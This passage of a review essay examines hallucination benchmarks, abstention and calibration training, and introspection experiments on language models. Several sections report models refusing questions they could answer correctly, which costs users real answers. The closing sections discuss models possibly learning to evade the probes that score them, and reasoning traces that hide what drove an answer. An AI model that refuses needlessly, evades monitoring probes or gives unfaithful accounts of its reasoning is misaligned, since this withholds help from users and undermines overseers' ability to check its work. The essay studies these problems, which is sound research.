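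In the three fields with citations, models made more errors in later turns, and some of these errors repeated earlier ones. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning reused 20% of the incorrect references from its first answer, and Opus 4.5 reused 4%. Single-question tests such as AA-Omniscience cannot detect either effect. However, the newest models tested in *HalluHard* came out in December 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence about the models that now lead AA-Omniscience.

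### Do models know what they don't know?

Neither benchmark includes a question about confidence. AA-Omniscience records abstentions, which show whether a model's confidence fell below some threshold but not whether that confidence was accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon abstained or gave a partial answer on about 37 questions in 100. It judged its own knowledge very well if it would have got all of them wrong, but if it would have got a third of them right, its caution deprived the user of about a dozen correct answers. The test doesn't make the model answer these questions, so the results can't distinguish between the two cases.

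Fan and colleagues tested abstention on a separate set of 350 short questions. Some were about things that do not exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar", and others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery. Models were usually more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because training data contains traces of an obscure painting, which give a model some chance of guessing correctly, but no traces of an invented mountain. If that is right, tests built on made-up entities will overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the answer in ordinary use, where people ask about obscure papers and minor court cases more often than about things that do not exist.

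Developers' figures can blur the same distinction. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as well calibrated because it gave wrong answers to only 12.1% of the questions on a multilingual factual test and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. Those figures show useful restraint, but not calibration. If the remaining 32.7% were all correct, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The figures also don't show how many of the "Unsure" questions it could have answered.

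Asking a model for a percentage confidence with each answer gives a more direct measure, but calibration error depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer on such a test and its accuracy rises from 10% to 40%, its calibration error falls from 80 points to 50. Its stated confidence still doesn't help identify the wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer.

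So a falling calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself show that models have got better at recognising their mistakes. AUROC avoids this problem because the imagined model would score 0.5, which is chance, both before and after its accuracy rose.

### One model, best and worst

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in two other recent comparisons. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models name software packages that do not exist when writing code. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measures how often models fabricate the academic references they provide.

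| Test | What the rate measures | Haiku 4.5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience at launch | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26% | Lowest of 36 models |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Invented packages, as a share of packages mentioned | 3.6% | Lowest of 5 models |
| *HalluHard* without search | Claims that fail the citation check (whole responses in programming) | 79.5% | Third highest of 15 configurations |
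| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Fabricated references, as a share of references given | 56.8% | Highest of 10 models |

A plausible explanation is that Haiku has relatively little knowledge and acknowledges this when the prompt encourages it to. A request for references instead encourages a list, so a model that can recall few real papers has to invent some or stop early. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had the lowest fabrication rates in that study, 11.4% and 23.3%. They also gave far fewer references in response to the same prompts, about 3,300 to 3,600 each, compared with at least 5,393 for each of the other models.

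The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking even within a single study. In the package comparison, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages of the five models per package mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%). It refused almost a third of the prompts, which lowers the per-response rate because a refusal contains no invented packages. A programmer who wants code would care more about the per-package rate, because a refusal gives her nothing to install.

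### Choice of questions

Results for OpenAI's o3 show how much a model's hallucination rate can depend on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds in which the truth is fully specified. On its hardest grid-world tasks, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.5 (17.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (17.8%). In *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, o3 was among the three worst models, with a rate above 80%. *HalluWorld* mainly requires keeping track of a described situation, while *HalluScore* requires real-world knowledge, in Arabic, and resistance to misleading wording and false premises.

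Model rankings also vary by subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise choosing a model by its results in the relevant field. The benchmark's questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, so results for a field may not carry over to a topic such as German tax law.

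Benchmark makers also favor hard questions, which raises error rates. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the makers discard 800 questions that every model answers correctly, the model's error rate rises from 10% to 50%. Both rates are correct, but a user whose questions resemble the full set would see a rate closer to 10%. Makers have a good reason to choose harder questions, which is that they help distinguish between strong models. Vectara, which runs a leaderboard for errors in summaries, replaced its dataset because the top models' scores had bunched together.

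### Automated graders

Short answers are relatively easy to grade, but the grading rules can still be odd. Jackson and colleagues tell their grader that a number must match the reference answer to its last significant figure, yet one of their examples accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. Another example counts a reply as an abstention because it begins with an admission of ignorance, although it then names two candidates, one of them correct. Such cases probably have little effect on how models rank, but they make the percentages less exact than they look.

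Long answers require much more judgement to grade. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took around ten hours. The automated grader agreed with the students' consensus 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was real and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support in 92.5% of cases, so the grader was not far behind a person. SAFE, an older method that reads only search-engine snippets, agreed with the students on support 81.8% of the time. The sample is small and comes from only one of the four fields.

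How much harm grading errors do depends on the true error rate. Suppose a grader misjudges 12% of claims, whether they are supported or not. If a model's true hallucination rate is 60%, the grader will report

$$0.60\times0.88+0.40\times0.12=57.6\%,$$

which is close enough. If the true rate is 1%, it will report

$$0.01\times0.88+0.99\times0.12\approx12.8\%,$$

and almost all of the reported hallucinations will be mistakes by the grader. The high rates in *HalluHard* are thus fairly robust to this problem, though differences of two or three points between models are not. As models improve, graders have to improve as well, or benchmarks will mostly measure the graders.

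### Tools and settings

Web search can matter more than the choice of model. Google's FACTS benchmark tests models separately on answering from memory and answering with search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. The article also notes that a Google model leads the leaderboard, although Google keeps some questions private and documents its method. A memory test such as AA-Omniscience is a poor guide to the error rate of a chatbot with search switched on, and is more relevant to products that answer without search.

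Reasoning settings have a similar effect. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 25.7% with it set to high. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%), and Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 45% of claims at every level. Leaderboards often list a model at its highest setting, but free or fast products may use a lower one.

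### Developers' own figures

OpenAI reports a much lower error rate for GPT-5.2 than *HalluHard* does. AIGazine, an AI news site, cites the model's system card as reporting that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. *HalluHard*, by Fan and colleagues, found rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without for the same model. The results are compatible, because ordinary conversations contain fewer questions about obscure papers and OpenAI counted incorrect claims, not claims that a citation failed to support. But a grader can produce a figure as low as 0.8% only if it wrongly rejects fewer than one true claim in a hundred. If it also misses half of the false claims, the real rate is about twice as high.

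The same system card reports that 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. That is roughly what one would expect if a response contained seven or eight claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false. The rate per response is more relevant to someone who acts on a whole answer, and the gap between it and the rate per claim grows with the length of the answer. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 Thinking made errors in 1.5% of claims, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor, and in 8.8% of responses, compared with 7.3%.

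Comparing scores across system cards is risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in earlier cards, and that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. OpenAI attaches these warnings to its safety tests, but they apply equally to factuality tests. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model challenges a false premise. Mythos Preview did so 80% of the time and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so 76% of the time, but Anthropic had made the test harder, so neither result is comparable with those in earlier cards.

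Published figures can also be wrong. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test based on health conversations, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

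## Training and prompting experiments: fewer false statements, and at what cost

Researchers have tested what makes a model more truthful by changing only its prompt or only the reward used in training. In most of these experiments, false answers fell largely because the model abstained more often, so the number of correct answers lost matters as much as the number of false answers avoided.

### Announcing the score in the prompt

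I-CALM, a method by Zong and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adds to the prompt a request for a confidence with each answer, a scoring rule, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under the scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which shows whether abstaining avoided an error or withheld a correct answer.

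The main test used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when asked plainly, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. That is about 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite went from answering almost 100% of the questions to answering 71%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44% to 32%. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, went from answering 96% to answering 45%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 68% to 52%.

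However, the models did not answer according to the payoffs. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which beats 0.4 only if $p$ is above 0.7. A model that estimated its chances well and answered only above that threshold would be right in more than 70% of its answers, but none of the three models was.

In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, so that GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Its error rate stayed at about 42%. They also tried a reward of 40 for abstaining, far more than any answer could earn. The error rate fell to 29%, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it could give. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but a user can't choose payoffs that will produce a particular error rate.

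Removing one part of the prompt at a time gives several points on the trade-off between coverage and error for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| I-CALM without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% |
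| I-CALM without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |

Among the first five prompts, lower coverage went with a lower error rate, so choosing among them mostly means deciding how much coverage to give up for fewer errors. The last prompt is an exception, because it produced fewer answers than the simple instruction and still had a higher error rate.

Lowering the error rate without answering fewer questions requires a better way of telling right answers from wrong ones, and I-CALM's results on this are mixed. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and showing only the top 56% gave an error rate of 32%, slightly lower than I-CALM's. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better than this kind of ranking on average, but that average combines a loss of about 8% on GPT-5 mini with gains of about 16% on Gemini and 78% on Llama, the oldest of the three models.

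A plain instruction to abstain has less predictable effects. It made Llama-3-8B refuse 99.8% of the PopQA questions. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested a similar instruction on three older OpenAI models, using 50 questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave no unsupported answers, but each refused one of the ten questions that the supplied text answered.

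### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

In the kind of reinforcement learning used here, a model writes several responses to the same question and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. If only right answers earn points, wrong answers and abstentions score the same, so training favors neither over the other. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstentions score above average in a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers. In groups that also contained a right answer, abstentions became rarer during training, so the models did not learn to abstain on every question.

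After Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the abstention reward, its wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from 32% to 31%. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, and its right answers from 23% to 19%. These figures are averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without documents to consult. Rewarding accuracy alone raised right answers to 37% for Llama and 29% for Qwen, but it also raised wrong answers to 63% and 71%. Models trained with the abstention reward therefore gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than those trained for accuracy alone, which would lower their scores on an accuracy leaderboard.

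A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, which is too low for some uses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt, using the threshold scoring rule as the reward. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model behaved much the same whatever the target.

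He and colleagues trace that failure to a routine step in the training algorithm, which divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four abstentions, which score 0, and four wrong answers. At a target of 50%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each abstention comes out at +1 and each wrong answer at −1. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1 and the target has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division, then gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets so that large penalties would not destabilise training.

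With this change, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still about nine points below the 90% requested.

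The next table converts several of these results into answers per 100 questions. The last row is approximate, because it combines averages across benchmarks.

| Change | Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM prompt | GPT-5 mini | 45 → 36 | 52 → 20 | 3.6 |
| I-CALM prompt | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56 → 48 | 44 → 23 | 2.8 |
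| Abstention reward | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 31 | 53 → 21 | 30 |
| Abstention reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 23 → 19 | 61 → 13 | 12 |
| Target raised from 10% to 90% | Qwen3-4B | 55 → 41 | 26 → 10 | 1.2 |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and questions differ. Its values probably depend a good deal on each model's starting point. Llama-3.1-8B answered many questions it was unlikely to get right, and refusing those loses almost no correct answers. Qwen3-4B already abstained on a fifth of questions at the 10% target, so it had already refused most of the questions it was unlikely to get right. Raising its target to 90% is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 85% as much harm as a right answer does good.

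### What refusals cost the user

Commercial models differ widely in how they balance this trade-off. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models to write short overviews of randomly chosen entries in Wikidata, an open database, and to include three specific details in each. An automated check first classified each response as a refusal, a misdescription of the subject or a broadly correct description, and then checked the details.

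| Per 100 questions | Declined | Misdescribed the subject | Described the right subject | Details wrong or missing in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 22 | 78 | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 4 | 46 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 7 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 7 | 83 | 24% |

GPT-5-mini misdescribed 18 fewer subjects than GPT-4.1 mini, but it also described 32 fewer correctly. It probably knows at least as much as the older model, although the test cannot show this. If it does, almost two-thirds of its extra refusals were on subjects it could have identified correctly. Some of those answers would have been poor, given how many details GPT-4.1 mini got wrong. GPT-5 misdescribed few subjects while declining only a tenth of the questions, so a model can have a low error rate without abstaining often. Even with its extra refusals, GPT-5-mini got wrong or left out more than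 a quarter of the details in the answers it gave. The check of whether an answer described the right subject agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

*CalibraRL* (2026) gives more direct evidence of needless refusals. It examines questions that a model sometimes answered and sometimes met with "I don't know". When the model did answer, it was mostly wrong on many of these questions, but it was right more than half the time on some and almost always right on a few. As a remedy, the paper makes the reward for abstaining depend on how well the model can answer each question.

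### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that attaches an accurate confidence to every answer leaves the decision to the user, who may accept a 60% chance for a pub quiz but not for a prescription. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained for this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

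$$R = c-(q-c)^2 .$$

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

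The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and score 0, the best possible score, while an answer with an accurately stated confidence of 60% would average −0.24. The logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, fails even with the correctness term added, because an accurately stated 50% would average $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

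Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Training with the usual reward gave a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The new reward cut the error to 0.03, and accuracy fell only to 62.1%. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

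Most of this gain came from getting the overall level of confidence right. The Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with 62% accuracy would score 0.24 by stating 62% confidence every time. The new reward also helped identify wrong answers, raising AUROC from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69.

The gains carried over only partly to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. Lee and Lee (2026) retested the method in *RL-ARC* on models trained on mathematics problems. When Qwen2.5-7B answered other kinds of questions, its calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.20, but its AUROC was only 0.54. Its confidence figures were more realistic, but they would have given a user almost no help in finding the errors. The newer Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.66.

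Damani and colleagues prove that the ideal solution loses no accuracy, but actual training may not reach it. In Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, accuracy was lower with the calibration reward than with the usual reward, by about 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lee and Lee's own version also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and further reduced calibration error, but on new subjects the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.54.

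### Training a separate selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a selector to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared a trained selector with a simpler baseline on Qwen3-14B. For the baseline, they asked the original model whether its answer was true, converted its response into a calibrated probability, and showed the answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. The selector was an add-on to the same model, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

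On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, users would see about 11 more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the selector lowered the whole curve. Using the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original probabilities brought no improvement, so the gain came from better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

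None of the four reinforcement learning variants consistently outperformed the others, and the results changed direction between repeated runs. This is weak evidence against training the answering model, because each run used only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 examples in He and colleagues' experiment. On a second set of factual questions, the selector did worse than always abstaining. It answered fewer than one in ten questions, and the automatic grader marked 43% of those answers wrong, though some were correct but worded differently. An audit of 150 responses from both sets found that the grader had wrongly rejected 40, but correcting these did not change the TriviaQA finding.

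### Long answers

When an answer contains many claims, a model can also reduce its error rate by saying less. If it cuts an answer from 20 claims with 4 errors to 10 claims with 1 error, its error rate halves, but the reader loses 7 true claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its model tended to shorten long answers during training. Common factuality scores do not measure this loss because they assess only the claims an answer makes, as *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out. Its remedy is to reward the model for covering a checklist of information a good answer should contain.

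Grading long answers is also expensive, because every claim has to be checked. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, replaced most of that checking with probes in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to label claims in long answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the system asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score was the main part of the training reward. Probe scoring cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

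The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points came from Gemma making fewer errors by default after training. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. These last two gains require the probes to keep running in the finished product. The 58% figure also involved generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and choosing the best.

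The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10-point gain does not seem to come from saying less. The system still missed 44% of false claims and mishandled 42% of those it caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the same mistakes could appear in both. Training against a probe might also teach a model to evade it. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They saw no sign of evasion, but concede that it could appear with longer training.

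All of these training experiments used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Only the I-CALM prompt was tried on recent commercial models, and those were small versions answering short questions. Larger models may lose more right answers for each error avoided, because they know more and so make fewer hopeless guesses, which can be removed with little loss. But if larger models are also better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, the same rewards could make them lose fewer right answers.

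## Self-reports and internal probes: can a model tell when it is wrong?

Training can make a model's stated confidence more realistic and still leave users unable to find its errors. But the model may hold more useful information about an answer than it states. Researchers look for this information by asking the model about its own state, or by using a separate tool to read its activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as it processes text.

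Self-reports are hard to test because models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own minds. A model can therefore write a convincing account of an inner state whether or not the state exists. To test whether a report depends on the state it describes, researchers need to know the state in advance.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by creating the state. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, calls the method concept injection. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "bread", the experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread", records the activations just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for other words. The experimenter then starts a new conversation, explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so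 on half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. On injection trials, a program adds the pattern at one layer as the model answers:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's own activations, $\mathbf{v}$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is the strength. On control trials the program adds nothing. The prompt is the same in both cases, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the activations.

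Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must run inside the network, which rules out a model inferring its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the fact about its state internally before putting it into words. A model could fail this last condition if researchers steer it towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the steering made that word likely. Asking whether it detects an injected thought makes this shortcut harder, but Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

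Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine production models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, reported the injection before writing the concept word, and stayed coherent. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 control trials. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

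In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the reply denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4.1 did much worse without an explanation of the set-up. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

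Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 errors. A model that detected its own errors as well as Opus 4.1 detected injections would flag 10 of them and miss 40. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the model would also flag about 28 of the 950 right answers, nearly three for every error it caught. These estimates assume that a false answer disturbs the activations as an injection does. Lindsey warns that injection is unlike anything that happens in training or ordinary use, so it is unclear how the results carry over.

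### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

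About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could read the content of the injection, its wrong guesses should at least resemble the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but have little access to what it is, and that when the models do name the concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

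In a second experiment that supports this, the researchers replaced the model's acknowledgement "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", before asking the question. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while detection rose by at most 11.4.

Their controls also weaken the detection result. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, which suggests that injections biased them towards answering yes to this kind of question. Even at a layer where this bias was weaker, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains.

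A warning that doesn't say what is wrong could still help a user, since she only needs to know which answer to look up. But the model's explanation of the warning would be worth little, and the absence of a warning would be hard to interpret. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied injections even though its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detecting them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

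The denials seem to come partly from training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Google's Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. One responds to disturbances and suppresses the other, which otherwise produces a default "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. But training after pretraining also seems to help models tell when a concept has been injected. Without it, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo, reliable discrimination first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected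 responses.

### What a correct report proves

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test of introspection has to meet two conditions. The model must need information that is not available from the input, and its report must come from a representation *of* its own state, not just a reaction to that state. They compare a mere reaction to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in the usual sense.

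Singh and colleagues first re-examined a test by Ji-An and colleagues that did not involve injection. The model read sentences describing right and wrong conduct, each labeled according to the activations it had produced in the model, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input alone, before the network had processed it, and the classifier matched or beat the model. When they replaced the labels with ones that did not follow the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label. Success in the original test therefore did not require access to internal states.

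Concept injection meets the first condition, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were "injected" and "not injected", but they often called the altered prompts injections too. When "altered prompt" was added as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell injections from altered prompts. Llama favoured "injected" and Qwen favoured "nothing happened". Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their activations.

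Later work has examined how the reports arise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject a pattern at one of ten marked words, or at none. They read only the first word of the answer, so the model cannot pick up clues from its own reply. Guessing would find the right position 10% of the time.

| Model | Injections located | Clean trials correctly answered "none" |
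|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. The averages also don't show how strongly the results depended on format. Llama answered "none" on 97% of clean trials when the positions were labeled with letters in alphabetical order, but on only 13% when they were labeled with digits in random order.

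Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between words. Changing the output of 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported an injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named, and redirecting their attention to another word usually changed the answer to match. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states. Zou and colleagues reject the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection, and count it as introspection if the report depends on the change, the dependence is internal, and the answer does more than put the injected pattern into words.

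Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the information behind such reports can be very easy to read. They altered one of nine sentences inside the open model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one it was. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, and a simple probe reading its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe already scored 98.3%, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. The probe reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a mark that spreads through the network by itself, so a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own reasoning.

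Lindsey's central claim, that some reports depend on an internal state rather than on the text, still holds after these studies. But the critics have shown that this finding is more limited than it sounds. A model that detects a strong artificial disturbance may have no way of noticing that it has misremembered a court case, an error that arises in its normal processing.

Reports about ordinary decisions would be more useful, and some evidence suggests that models can give them. Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between items such as flats or refrigerators for 100 imaginary buyers, each of whom weighted five attributes by random amounts. The training examples showed only the choices. When asked later how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models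 gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for new kinds of item.

A correlation of 0.5 still leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and 0.75 leaves a little under half. The models' reports may also be based on stored facts about their preferences instead of on the decision process itself. A customer who wants to know why a model recommended one flat over another might not care about that difference.

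Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to report states that a researcher can check exactly. In one task, the model reports which of a layer's subnetworks it favoured for a particular word, and a guess may have only a 1 in 256 chance of being right. In another, it reports how uncertain it was about the next word. Geiping reports that models can learn such tasks without losing other abilities. But uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about the facts, because a model can be almost certain how a popular myth continues even though the myth is false.

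### Do reasoning traces mention what drove the answer?

Many products display some version of the model's reasoning, and users may take it as an explanation of the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a precise standard for when reasoning explains an answer. The prompt should affect the answer through the reasoning trace, so that the trace determines the answer and the model could not have reached it directly from the prompt.

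The usual test plants a hint. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that the model answers correctly, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and a grader checks whether the trace admits this:

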